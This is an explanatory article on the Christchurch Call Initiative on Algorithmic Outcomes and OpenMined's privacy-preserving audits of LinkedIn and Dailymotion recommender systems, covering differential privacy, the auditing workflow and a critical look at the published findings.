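# The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes and OpenMined's recommender system audit pilots

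## What was the initiative, and why was it set up?

The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes was set up to let people outside social media companies study how those companies' software selects what each user sees. New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced it in September 2022, and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source privacy software, built the tools. Its first project, Phase 1, ended on 11 November 2023. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, four external researchers had by then sent queries to LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion and received answers without seeing the underlying data.

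The Christchurch Call is named after the attack of 15 March 2019, when a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed it live on Facebook. The footage was viewed about 4,000 times before Facebook removed it, and the company took down 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, as Clark (2024) recounted in *After the Christchurch attacks, Twitter made a deal with Jacinda Ardern*. A New Zealand government report later found that online material had helped to radicalise the attacker.

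Two months after the attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. It is a set of commitments by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC) online. The NZ Herald reported that seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight large technology companies attended the launch. Dozens more governments joined later. Much of the Call concerns removing material quickly, but the companies also promised to review the algorithms and other processes that "may drive users towards and/or amplify" TVEC.

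Three years later, that promise had produced little. InternetNZ reported in *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call* that several speakers at the Call's 2022 summit complained of a lack of progress on the algorithm commitments. Third parties still had too little data to audit the systems involved.

### Recommender systems and the problem of access

The algorithms at issue are recommender systems, which choose and rank the posts or videos a platform shows each user. They track what a person clicks on, likes, shares or ignores, and give priority to items similar to those the person engaged with. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) comp ​ares such a system to a personal newspaper editor for every user. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues wrote for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body through which governments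 draw on AI experts, and their work is one of the main sources of the initiative.

The concern behind the initiative starts with a feedback loop in recommender systems. The system chooses what a user sees and then learns from the user's reactions, so an early guess about someone's tastes can reinforce itself and narrow the feed. Researchers at Google DeepMind had demonstrated this narrowing in a theoretical analysis. People also have a small but measurable tendency to share posts that express moral outrage, attack a political out-group or contain falsehoods. If the system picks up a little of that tendency at every update, it could in principle lead some users gradually towards extremist material.

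In 2022, it was unclear whether this happened on real platforms, and outside researchers had found conflicting evidence. One team ran robot accounts on YouTube and found that recommendations could lead them from milder right-wing channels to more extreme ones. Another team used YouTube's public recommendation data and found that traffic flowed towards the moderate channels instead. But that data described recommendations for an anonymous viewer with no history, so it left out the personalisation that had caused the worry. Robot accounts have a similar weakness because they follow simple rules and have little viewing history. Studies of volunteers' browsing depend on who volunteers, and people drifting towards extremism may well decline.

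Companies have a much better method, the A/B test, which they use routinely. They assign large groups of users at random to different versions of the recommender system and compare how the groups behave. Random assignment lets a researcher attribute a difference to the system rather than to the users' politics, friends or age. Knott and colleagues thought no outside method was nearly as good.

The companies had reasons to keep outsiders away from such data, since logs of what people watch and read are personal and the ranking methods are trade secrets. Beers and Toner (2025) noted in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that when a company did agree to a study, it typically involved lengthy legal agreements, a visit to a secure facility or tight limits on the questions. OpenMined added in *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*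 that researchers took on significant legal liability, and that under some arrangements both data and code were deleted after a fixed period, so nobody could repeat the work. Because of these burdens, independent research rarely covered more than one platform, although extremist material moves between several.

### From a research proposal to a Cabinet paper

In 2021 the Global Partnership on AI group proposed a way around the problem, called a "fact-finding study". External researchers would work with a company's engineers and lawyers, under a non-disclosure agreement, to design a test of whether the recommender system affects users' attitudes towards TVEC. Company staff would then run the test while a few embedded outsiders checked that they followed the design, and the two sides would publish the results as an ordinary scientific paper.

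The group recognised that researchers would find very little TVEC to measure in a live experiment, because platforms delete it as soon as they identify it. It suggested using stored logs of earlier A/B tests, which may still record how users reacted to items that moderators identified only later. Another option was to measure engagement with related material, such as hate speech or posts that a platform classes as borderline.

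Talks with Twitter, YouTube and Facebook followed, according to *Governance and Human Rights*, a page by CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that supports the project. The talks with Twitter, which New Zealand's government brokered, went furthest. Twitter informally offered to run the fact-finding study and wanted to tie it to a partnership with OpenMined that it had announced in January 2022. That partnership was on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which let someone compute on data while limiting what they learn about it. The discussions lapsed, but later in 2022 governments backed a new effort involving Twitter, OpenMined and recommender systems.

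Meanwhile, the proposal had gone before a working group of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, the industry's body on the subject. Members asked whether users would need to give fresh consent and raised concerns about privacy. Knott and colleagues reported that the privacy concerns were mainly about the embedded researchers, who would see individual records, and much less about the published averages. OpenMined's approach addresses this concern because outsiders don't need to see the records.

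Even so, the group had reservations about putting the software first. Twitter had already published one large internal study without any PETs, by releasing only aggregate results, so the technology was "clearly not essential" to the study the group had in mind. Legislators were already drafting rules for recommender systems, and a delay would leave them working without evidence. The group also doubted that software could replace conversations with company engineers, especially the moderation staff who build the classifiers that detect TVEC. It still welcomed the initiative, although it had asked for a study of TVEC and the initiative would build a means of access before any such study began.

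Ardern put that project to her ministers in September 2022. In *Christchurch Call Research Partnership* (2022), a paper published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, she asked for NZ$917,000 from the discretionary Prime Minister's Emerging Priorities Fund. She argued that a lack of independent research on algorithms was holding back the Call, and that a software tool could help overcome the "regulatory and commercial obstacles" to doing more. She noted that the question had become a priority in her recent joint statements with the leaders of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. She said only that the tools "in time could help" to reduce the spread of TVEC. The Cabinet Social Wellbeing Committee agreed on 14 September and the full Cabinet confirmed the decision on 19 September, the day before the planned announcement. Ministers asked Ardern to report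 back in late 2023.

### The September 2022 announcement

The partners went public at the Call's leaders' summit in New York. AmCham New Zealand, in *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022), carried their full statement, which envisaged about nine months of work at a cost of about US$1.5 million. The plan had three milestones:

1. build the software and systems;
2. run a proof of concept on synthetic data, to show that the system works;
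3. have trusted partners test it on real datasets and show that results are reproducible.

New Zealand contributed money and coordinated with the Call's other members. The United States supported the initiative, and the two governments were to make sure that the results served the whole Call community and suited different kinds of platform. Twitter offered its data and its machine learning ethics team for the first real test. Microsoft gave money and was "exploring options" for a test on a different platform.

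The initiative's funding is not entirely clear. Ardern's Cabinet paper described a project "jointly funded" with the US government, Twitter and Microsoft, while RNZ, in *PM Jacinda Ardern announces initiative to research social media algorithms* (2022), named only New Zealand and Microsoft as funders. Microsoft, in *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022), put its pledge at US$500,000. New Zealand's share was worth somewhat more at the exchange rate of the time. The partners' statement gave no source for the remaining money, about a third of the budget.

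None of the milestones required a finding about TVEC. The partners acknowledged that the initiative would not reveal everything about what algorithms do online, but wrote that it would help researchers access the data they needed to find out. The pilot could therefore meet all its targets without answering the question behind the Call's commitment.

Critics at the time were more troubled by which companies were absent. Rawhiti-Connell, in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement*, pointed to Meta, Google and TikTok's owner ByteDance, whose combined revenue she put at twice New Zealand's GDP. Meta and Google had both signed the Call, including its promise on algorithms, but took no part in the initiative. Ardern replied that the tool, once built, could be used on many platforms. Rawhiti-Connell thought it unclear whether the absent companies would have to give permission.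 In practice they would. Beers and Toner observed that OpenMined's deployments have let the system's owner approve or refuse every research question, so researchers cannot use the tool to study a company that declines to install it.

There was also disagreement about whether to start with research. In RNZ's *Christchurch Call pushes against the algorithms* (2022), Evan Henshaw-Plath, who helped to create the company from which Twitter emerged, said that only regulation would change how the platforms behave, though he admitted that regulation is easy to get wrong. Ardern argued that governments could hardly regulate something so poorly understood. RNZ also noted that the plan had never included smaller services such as Telegram and Rumble, which it considered the most likely to host radicalising misinformation.

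### The Twitter test, and the move to LinkedIn and Dailymotion

For the test on real data, the partners chose Twitter's 2021 study of algorithmic amplification. Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team was to give trusted partners secure access so that they could replicate it, which outsiders had been unable to do. Twitter acknowledged in *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* that it could safely share only aggregate data, which limited other researchers' ability to check the findings.

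The 2021 study compared more than 46 million users whose feeds the recommender system ranked with a control group of more than 11 million who still saw posts in reverse chronological order. Ranking amplified political content in all seven countries, often making users more than twice as likely to see it. It also favoured politicians on the right over those on the left in every country except Germany.

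This was a sensible way to test a new means of access, because the correct answer was already known. It would not have shown anything directly about TVEC, since the study covered elected politicians and news outlets.

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, five weeks after the announcement. He soon fired Vijaya Gadde, the senior executive who had spoken for the company when the initiative began. Ardern spoke of "unknown territory" when asked about Twitter's part in the project (The Spinoff, *'Unknown territory'*, 2022). Within days the META team was gone too, according to posts by former members that Gizmodo collected. Luczak-Roesch concluded in *What does Elon Musk's Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2022) that everyone the New Zealand government had planned to work with had left, and that the work would probably never happen.

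In December, after meeting Musk, Macron announced that Twitter would stay in the Call, and a New Zealand official confirmed this to the NZ Herald. The company, by then renamed X, was still listed as a member in April 2024. Its membership was separate from the test, which neither Macron nor Musk mentioned.

Later accounts of Phase 1 differ on Twitter's role. The UK government's case study, *OpenMined*, which OpenMined evidently wrote itself, lists deployments only at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. Beers and Toner, of Georgetown University, describe the Dailymotion project and mention "similar collaborations with Twitter and LinkedIn". They give no details of any work at Twitter, and may mean the partnership that began in January 2022, before the sale. Neither account mentions a replication of the amplification study, and it very probably did not happen, since the responsible team was gone.

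LinkedIn probably joined through Microsoft, which owns it, was already looking for a second place to run the test, and had singled out in its pledge LinkedIn's efforts to explain its recommender system. No account of the pilots explains why the French platform Dailymotion in particular took part, though France co-founded the Call and the partners had said that other companies could join in later phases. Because the sites changed, the partners could no longer check the system against the published result they had planned to use.

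According to *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), a technical paper that uses the audits as case studies, LinkedIn and Dailymotion opened production data to external researchers because no auditor would see an individual's record. The companies could also enforce their own privacy rules, including differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result.

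## How could researchers study the data without seeing it?

The researchers used PySyft, OpenMined's open-source Python library, which lets someone write an analysis on their own computer and run it on someone else's server. The researcher sends code to the platform, which keeps the logs and returns only the answer.

### One query from start to finish

In one Dailymotion query described by Beers and Toner, researchers wanted to know whether the platform's algorithms gave extra prominence to sexual or violent videos. Dailymotion first loaded a dataset onto a PySyft server. The data linked each video's ID, title and tags to a measure of how heavily the algorithm recommended it. Such a server runs in the company's own cloud account, so the raw data never leave its systems, according to the UK government's case study on OpenMined, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets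 with PySyft*.

Dailymotion also gave the researchers mock data, which had the same structure as the real dataset but none of its contents. They used it to develop their code, then sent Dailymotion the topic, the code and a precise explanation of their method. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run.

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a tutorial from June 2023, describes the practical steps. The researcher registers an account on the server, browses the list of datasets and downloads the mock version. They write ordinary Python and test it on the mock data, then package it as a function tied to one dataset and submit it. An employee of the platform reads the code and tries it on the mock data. The two may discuss changes by email before the employee decides whether to approve it.

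In the tutorial, the employee then runs the function on the real data and sees the result before releasing it. A platform that works this way can withhold results it dislikes, as well as reject requests. Beers and Toner mention only that Dailymotion reviewed the proposal, so it is unclear whether its staff also reviewed the results before releasing them.

The four researchers worked remotely, three from the United States and one from the United Kingdom. One of them first gathered descriptive statistics from both platforms, and the others built their projects on those figures. According to the UK government's case study, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

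### How this compares with other forms of access

The simplest alternative is for the company to hand over a copy of the data or the model. This gives the researcher the most freedom, but OpenMined argued that even a confidentiality agreement does little to control what people do with information once they have it. A copy can also become outdated as the company changes its live system, and a researcher who receives a whole model needs the computers and engineers to run it.

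Some organisations bring researchers to the data instead. At the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, a researcher with special sworn status enters a secure building without electronic devices, writes an analysis there and leaves without the results. An employee reviews the work, runs the code and sends the researcher the output. This lets researchers ask a wide range of questions, but only if they can get clearance and travel there.

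A company can also build an interface (an API) that lets outsiders request particular figures. This is cheap when many people want the same figures, but each new type of question needs more engineering, and the company can cite the cost as a reason to refuse.

PySyft combines features of all of these. Researchers can use mock data to write their own code, much as they would with a copy of the data, and can work from anywhere. It otherwise resembles the secure data centre, where an insider also checks and runs an outsider's code. OpenMined reported that the method freed researchers from legal liability because they never saw the underlying data. Beers and Toner found that Dailymotion and the researchers could skip an extensive legal review.

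In a later submission to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, OpenMined wrote that such tools could reduce a months-long process to hours or days, but it gave no timings from the pilots. OpenMined also objects to company-built interfaces because the company decides which audits to permit. PySyft has the same problem, since the company must approve every request.

### Differential privacy and the privacy budget

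Query results can reveal information about individuals even when the raw data is hidden. Suppose a researcher asks how many users watched a video, then asks for the same count with one user left out. Each total is harmless alone, but the difference between them reveals whether that user watched it. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise, so that the results look much the same whether or not any one person is in the data.

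Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks all the records of a single user. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

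The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. At an epsilon of 0.5, the data can make a result at most about 1.65 times as likely. At an epsilon of 5, the factor is about 148. A second number, δ (delta), is normally tiny and allows results to exceed that limit slightly. A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy and noisier answers.

The amount of noise also depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the true answer. If each person counts at most once, a count has a sensitivity of 1. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away symmetrically on both sides. The typical size of the noise, called the scale, is the sensitivity divided by epsilon.

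Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a researcher asks how many users saw a job advertisement, counting each user once. With an epsilon of 0.5, the noise has a scale of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and the published count falls within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. An error of 6 hardly matters if the true count is 40,000, but it would make a count of 8 useless.

Privacy losses add up over repeated queries, since someone who asks the same question often enough can average out the noise. The data owner therefore sets a privacy budget, a limit on the total loss. If the budget is 2, the researcher can make four queries at an epsilon of 0.5 each, or eight at 0.25 with twice as much noise in each answer.

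More noise is needed if one user can appear in many rows, as in a log of impressions. If a user can appear in up to 100 rows, removing that person could change a count of rows by 100, so the scale of the noise has to rise from 2 to 200 to give the same protection. The published figure would then fall within about 600 of the true one 95% of the time. If the owner kept the scale at 2, each row would still have an epsilon of 0.5, but the user's 100 rows together would have an epsilon of 50, which is practically no protection. Owners can reduce the noise by capping the number of rows per user, but this discards some of the data on the most active users' behaviour.

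The unit of privacy determines whether the protection covers a person or a single row of data. Kifer and colleagues considered protection for the whole user much more desirable, and called protection for single actions a "principled compromise". Facebook made that compromise when it released data on the web links people shared. It disclosed this choice and added enough noise to give 99% of users close to user-level protection.

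The unit of privacy mattered at LinkedIn too. Each of the roughly 70 million rows recorded the top-ranked post in one user's feed for one session, according to OpenDP, the open-source project whose software added the noise. A member who opened the site every day could therefore appear in many rows. Neither OpenDP's account nor *Private Map-Secure Reduce* gives the epsilon or the unit of privacy, so they do not show how strong the protection was.

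LinkedIn had experience with the stronger kind. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) described a marketing analytics system that protected whole users and enforced a strict privacy budget, but that does not establish what the company did in the pilot. Such gaps are common. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies disclose too little about their privacy settings, and supported creating a public registry of epsilons.

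For large totals, LinkedIn could probably have protected whole users without losing much accuracy. Spread evenly over the 18 industry categories in the data, 70 million rows come to almost 4 million per category, and noise with a scale of 200 would barely change totals of that size. Rare material is harder to study this way. OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft* advised against using differential privacy on small datasets or subsets, because noise can badly distort the results. This could be a problem for any study of TVEC, since so little of it stays on the platforms.

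### Different rules at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

LinkedIn required researchers to write their queries with the OpenDP library and stay within a privacy budget that its data managers set. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* describes a budget for each request. This caps the total privacy loss only if the company also limits the number of requests, and the paper does not mention such a limit.

It is also unclear how much of this the software enforced. According to the UK government's case study, PySyft enforced the budget automatically. But OpenMined wrote in its guide to differential privacy that PySyft has no such feature built in. Researchers add the noise in their own code, using a library such as OpenDP, and both sides must track the budget. The guide covers PySyft in general, so the 2023 version may have worked differently. However, OpenDP's description of the LinkedIn pilot fits the guide well.

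Fully automatic privacy enforcement would conflict with one of PySyft's main attractions, the freedom to submit almost any Python code. Kifer and colleagues pointed out that no program can determine whether every possible piece of code is differentially private. Systems that guarantee privacy therefore restrict users to a set of approved operations. LinkedIn gave up some flexibility by requiring OpenDP, in return for building blocks designed for differential privacy.

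Sources disagree about Dailymotion's rules. The UK government's case study describes all results as differentially private, with an automatically enforced budget. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* reports that Dailymotion instead chose manual approval, with its data governance team reviewing every query. The paper is more likely to be right about the platform's rules because it distinguishes between Dailymotion and LinkedIn, and because all four people who wrote the Christchurch Call's technical report on the audits also co-wrote the paper. OpenDP also mentions a differential privacy requirement only at LinkedIn.

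Even so, the same paper refers to a "differentially private" calculation in its Dailymotion results. The researchers may have added noise to some answers although the platform did not require it. The case study also mentions "manual and automated means of differential privacy", with the manual kind meant for organisations new to these technologies. That term may be meant to cover Dailymotion's reviews.

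Manual review and differential privacy protect against different risks. An employee can spot a query that would expose a trade secret, such as how much traffic each algorithm handles. Differential privacy would not prevent that exposure, because it hides each person's contribution but leaves overall patterns visible. But an employee may approve two reasonable-looking counts without noticing that the difference between them identifies someone.

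*Private Map-Secure Reduce*, published two years after the pilots, describes them as examples of a later and more ambitious design, in which many data holders each compute a partial answer and special servers combine the answers, in some versions using cryptography. The pilots used a simpler setup, in which each platform ran approved code on its own logs and a single server handled the output. According to the paper, access controls were sufficient when combined with differential privacy at LinkedIn or manual approval at Dailymotion.

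### Problems with the mock data

Mock data are supposed to let researchers find their mistakes before they use the real data. In OpenMined's tutorial, the mock dataset has the same size, columns and data types as the real one, but invented values. LinkedIn's mock dataset, however, was smaller than the real one, and its values followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real data had long tails and many outliers.

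As a result, code that worked on the mock data ran into unforeseen problems on LinkedIn's servers. The researchers had to make further requests to learn what the real data looked like, and rework their analysis as they went. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* says that the mock data were sometimes misleading, but that the researchers could not have run successful queries without them.

Differential privacy makes this sort of mismatch a bigger problem. To calculate a private average, for instance, a researcher normally sets an upper limit on each value, because one extreme user could otherwise change the result a lot. A limit that suits a bell curve would cut off much of a long tail. A very high limit avoids that but requires more noise. Finding a good limit may take extra queries, which also use up the privacy budget. In the illustrative example above, a researcher who used two queries to learn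 the data's range would have only two left for the research question.

More realistic mock data would help, but they can create a privacy risk. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* lists a few samples of real data, or an old snapshot, as possible sources. Either could give the researcher real people's records, which the arrangement was meant to prevent. A safer option is to publish basic statistics about the real data, with noise added, before anyone writes a detailed analysis. The first researcher's descriptive work partly served this purpose.

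### What the researchers had to take on trust

The pilots kept the platforms' data private much better than they protected researchers against fake or altered data. According to Beers and Toner, Phase 1 used the simplest of OpenMined's setups. OpenMined acknowledged in its tutorial that auditors using this setup must trust the company being audited not to fake, swap or tamper with the data, because the auditors never see it.

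LinkedIn and Dailymotion supplied the logs themselves. Either company could have left out a particular month, group of users or type of post, and researchers who saw only mock data and summary results would have had little chance of noticing. OpenMined told Ofcom in its submission that the outside party must also trust the company to run the code as written. None of these accounts suggests that either platform cheated, but the researchers could not rule it out under this setup.

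The embedded researchers in the Global Partnership on AI's earlier proposal might have noticed if data were missing. PySyft kept outsiders away from the records, so it lacked this partial check.

The platforms also saw the researchers' code, so they knew what the researchers were looking for. Even a platform that answers honestly can shape what the public learns by refusing some requests. Beers and Toner do not report how many requests the platforms turned down, if any. The UK government's case study claims that the approach can enable "truly independent third party audits at scale", which is hard to accept while the company under audit approves each request.

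OpenMined has proposed technical remedies for some of these problems. Its tutorial described five setups, and the more advanced ones would add checks that the data are genuine. In early 2025, Beers and Toner reported that OpenMined was developing a way for researchers to keep their code private. Checks for deleted logs or substituted models were still possibilities for future setups.

The submission to Ofcom describes two of the remedies in more detail. One is to run the audit in a secure enclave, a protected chip that can prove which program it ran. OpenMined wrote that the full system did not exist yet, although most of its parts were ready for testing before deployment. The audited company would still have to send the right data to the enclave, so OpenMined also proposed a public registry. Companies would file a cryptographic fingerprint of their data or software, so auditors could check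 that they were working with the same version. OpenMined thought the registry could start fairly quickly, apart from its reliance on enclaves, if companies took part and a trusted body such as Ofcom hosted it.

A fingerprint can show that nobody changed a log after the company registered it, but not that the log was complete when registered. Researchers would therefore still have to trust the company to register complete logs, although OpenMined argued that the registry would ultimately remove the need to trust the company.

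## What did the audits find, and how far can the findings be trusted?

The main published findings are about the industries represented in LinkedIn's feed, how Dailymotion treated sexual and violent videos, and how unevenly each platform spread its recommendations. None is about terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC).

Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the technical report on the audits, *AI transparency in practice*, which the Christchurch Call published in 2024. *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, which the four wrote with OpenMined colleagues about a year later, summarises the report and gives its main figures.

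### Industries in the LinkedIn feed

The researchers used LinkedIn's log of the top post in each session to compare each industry's share of those posts with its share of US employment, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. The shares for technology, finance and law were two to three times what employment would predict. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* is inconsistent about which sectors were underrepresented. Its text refers to manual labour, but a caption refers to service and government work.

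The comparison can't show that the method uncovers "subtle algorithmic biases", although the paper presents the result as proof that it can. If technology workers held 5% of US jobs but wrote 12% of the posts on LinkedIn, a system that picked posts at random would give them 12% of the top places, or 2.4 times their share of employment, without favouring them. The paper also describes the pattern as a skew in "platform participation", which is a better reading. LinkedIn has members outside the US too, and the paper doesn't say whether the log covered only US members.

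To isolate the effect of ranking, the researchers would have needed to compare the posts that reached the top with the others that could have, but a log of top-ranked posts leaves those others out. The data did include two LinkedIn ranking systems, an "AI ranker" and a "traditional" one. Comparing the industries under each would have been a partial substitute, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

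The researchers also used data on users' education and the job advertisements they saw to ask whether the choice of algorithm affected who saw the advertisements. OpenMined listed the distribution of job postings across industries among the project's "meaningful analyses", but neither its summary nor *Private Map-Secure Reduce* gives a result. This is a significant gap, because people are less likely to apply for a vacancy they never see.

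### Suggestive videos on Dailymotion

Dailymotion supplied about 10 million recommendation records and an internal "suggestiveness score" that combined signals of sexual and violent content. Three algorithms produced the recommendations. Algorithm A handled 77% of the traffic and recommended videos across the full range of scores. Algorithms B and C recommended only videos that scored below 0.5.

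*Private Map-Secure Reduce* suggests that Dailymotion separated the content on purpose, to protect brands or comply with regulations. A sharp cutoff does look more like a deliberate rule than a pattern the software learned from users. But B and C might also serve parts of the site that have no suggestive videos. The log doesn't show which explanation is correct, though Dailymotion's engineers could presumably tell.

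Beers and Toner summarised the result differently, writing that Dailymotion's algorithms "do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content". The two accounts are compatible, but recommending videos across the full range of scores doesn't rule out amplifying suggestive ones. In a catalogue of 1,000 videos, 50 of which score above 0.5, an algorithm that gave those 50 videos 5% of its recommendations would not amplify them, while one that gave them 20% would recommend them at four times their share of the catalogue. Both algorithms would cover the full range of scores.

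Beers and Toner's conclusion rules out the second case, but they give no figures and don't say what they counted as proportionate. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* plots suggestiveness against view counts but gives no baseline for how many suggestive videos were available. The claim about amplification is therefore hard to check from these two accounts.

Both accounts also depend on Dailymotion's own scores. If its software missed some violent videos, the audit would have treated them as mild. Neither account describes a check of the scores against the videos. Because one number covers both sex and violence, an algorithm that promoted violent videos and held back sexual ones could appear neutral overall.

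### How unevenly the platforms spread recommendations

The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if every item gets the same number of recommendations, and approaches 1 if a single item gets them all. For n items, where item i gets xᵢ recommendations and the average is x̄, the formula is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

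It is the average difference in the number of recommendations between two items picked at random, divided by twice the average number of recommendations per item. The measure has some support in this setting. Research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute tested seven inequality measures on Twitter case studies and found them a useful complement to comparisons between demographic groups.

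*Private Map-Secure Reduce* gives these figures, with none for Dailymotion's Algorithm C:

| Platform and algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
| Dailymotion, Algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, Algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

A simple calculation can test whether the two columns are consistent. Suppose 100 videos share 1,000 recommendations and the top ten get 750 of them. The Gini coefficient is lowest if those ten get 75 each and the other 90 split the remaining 250 equally. It then equals the top ten's share of recommendations minus their share of videos, or 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. Inequality within either group would raise it. The reported 0.68 is above this minimum, so the figures are consistent.

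They are also surprisingly close to the minimum. Only 0.03 is left for all the inequality within the two groups. The Gini coefficient among the less popular videos is weighted by their share of videos times their share of recommendations (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225), so it could be at most 0.03 ÷ 0.225, or about 0.13. Nine-tenths of the videos would then have received nearly equal numbers of recommendations, whereas online popularity usually tails off gradually from a few hits to many items that hardly anyone sees. Algorithm B's figures imply much the same.

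The margins of error are wide enough that the true pattern could be somewhat more ordinary. The way the researchers grouped the videos, or the noise they added for privacy, might also explain the reported pattern. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* doesn't describe the calculation in enough detail to tell.

#### Comparing LinkedIn with Dailymotion

*Private Map-Secure Reduce* calls LinkedIn's distribution "more equitable", but the two platforms' figures may not measure the same thing. Dailymotion's figures count videos. OpenMined wrote that LinkedIn distributes content more evenly "across users", which could mean the people who write posts or those who see them. The paper doesn't specify the unit either.

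Even if LinkedIn's figures count posts, differences between the logs affect the result. LinkedIn recorded only the first post in each session, so posts that never came first are missing. Suppose that 50 of 100 posts each top two feeds and the other 50 top none. The Gini coefficient is 0.5 if all 100 posts count, but 0 if the log includes only the 50 that reached the top. A LinkedIn feed also draws heavily on a member's own connections, which limits how many feeds one post can reach, while Dailymotion can recommend the same video to almost anyone. The gap between the platforms may be real, but it isn't good evidence that LinkedIn's algorithm is fairer.

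#### Comparing the algorithms within each platform

It is doubtful that LinkedIn's two rankers differ at all. Their ranges, 0.29 to 0.33 and 0.26 to 0.30, overlap, and the paper doesn't define its margins of error. If each margin is one standard error (the typical size of a chance error), the difference of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.028, so chance could easily explain it. If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, the difference is slightly more than two standard errors, which would be weak evidence of a real difference. Both calculations assume that the two errors are independent.

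Even if the gap is real, it might come from differences between the two groups of users rather than between the rankers, unless LinkedIn assigned users to the rankers at random. The paper doesn't describe how LinkedIn assigned them.

The difference between Dailymotion's Algorithms A and B is much larger, at 0.24, and is unlikely to be due to chance. But B excluded the more suggestive videos and handled less traffic, so the two algorithms may have been drawing on different catalogues.

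### What the logs could not show

OpenMined described user logs in its 2023 tutorial as "gold-standard evidence" of an AI model's influence on the world, because they record real use instead of a laboratory test. Logs are very good evidence of what people saw, but measuring influence also requires knowing what would have happened under a different algorithm. If a log shows one user receiving many violent videos, the system may have steered the user towards them or responded to what the user was already looking for. An A/B test could distinguish between these explanations.

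Logs also stop when the user leaves the platform. The same tutorial gives the example of a film service that recommends something to watch before bed but has no record of whether the viewer slept badly. OpenMined proposed combining platform data with other organisations' records, such as health data, without anyone handing over raw records. The published accounts of the pilots don't describe doing this, and the technical report suggests adding other data sources in future to understand real-world effects.

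Some computer scientists have proposed a more direct way to examine the ranking. Platforms use software called relevance estimators to predict how much each user will care about each item, and the resulting scores strongly influence what people see. Under this proposal, an auditor would query the scores instead of studying past recommendations. For instance, the auditor could submit one job advertisement and compare its scores for two groups of equally qualified users. Because the advertisement stays the same and the auditor chooses the groups, differences in who logs in would not distort the result. The researchers argue that platforms could allow this without putting users' privacy at risk.

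Such a test would have suited the question about job advertisements at LinkedIn, but the pilots' setup probably didn't allow it. According to OpenMined's tutorial, the simplest setup covers fixed datasets, such as a log, and other types of question about a model require more advanced setups. Relevance scores are also limited, because they wouldn't show how recommendations change a person's views over time, and because a platform may apply further rules after calculating them.

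### How independent were the researchers?

*Private Map-Secure Reduce* calls the auditors "four independent researchers". They were outside LinkedIn and Dailymotion, but at least some had close ties to OpenMined, whose software they were testing.

The external researchers were very probably the four people who wrote the technical report. In OpenMined's *Interview with Dave Buckley* (2024), Buckley said that he "acted as an external researcher". He was based in London, which fits the account of one researcher in the United Kingdom and three in the United States. *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, which the same four people wrote, also uses "we" when it describes problems with the LinkedIn data. But no account of the pilots lists the four researchers by name.

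The paper gives OpenMined as the affiliation of all four, but it dates from 2025 and doesn't establish where they worked during the audits. Other records give a more mixed picture:

- **Dave Buckley** described the audits as the first project he worked on within OpenMined. By May 2024 he belonged to its policy team.
- **Jack Bandy** was finishing a doctorate at Northwestern University in May 2023 and was about to become an assistant professor elsewhere. OpenMined (2023) nevertheless referred to him as a core team member, and he co-wrote its auditing tutorial the following month.
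- **Ruchi Bhatia** was on the OpenMined team in March 2022, according to an interview with a colleague published by OpenMined (2022). The University of Oxford's *Ruchi Bhatia*, an undated profile, lists leading data science at OpenMined as a previous role, so she may have left before or after the audits.
- **Jiahao Chen** had the weakest known tie. The Singapore Conference on AI's *CHEN Jiahao* (2023) lists him that December as the owner of a company called Responsible AI LLC. OpenMined had thanked him for feedback on its tutorial.

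*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes third-party auditors as typically independent researchers or journalists. The pilots' researchers only partly fit that description. They were independent of the companies whose algorithms they studied, which is the more important kind of independence for the findings about LinkedIn and Dailymotion. None of these ties is a reason to think the figures are wrong.

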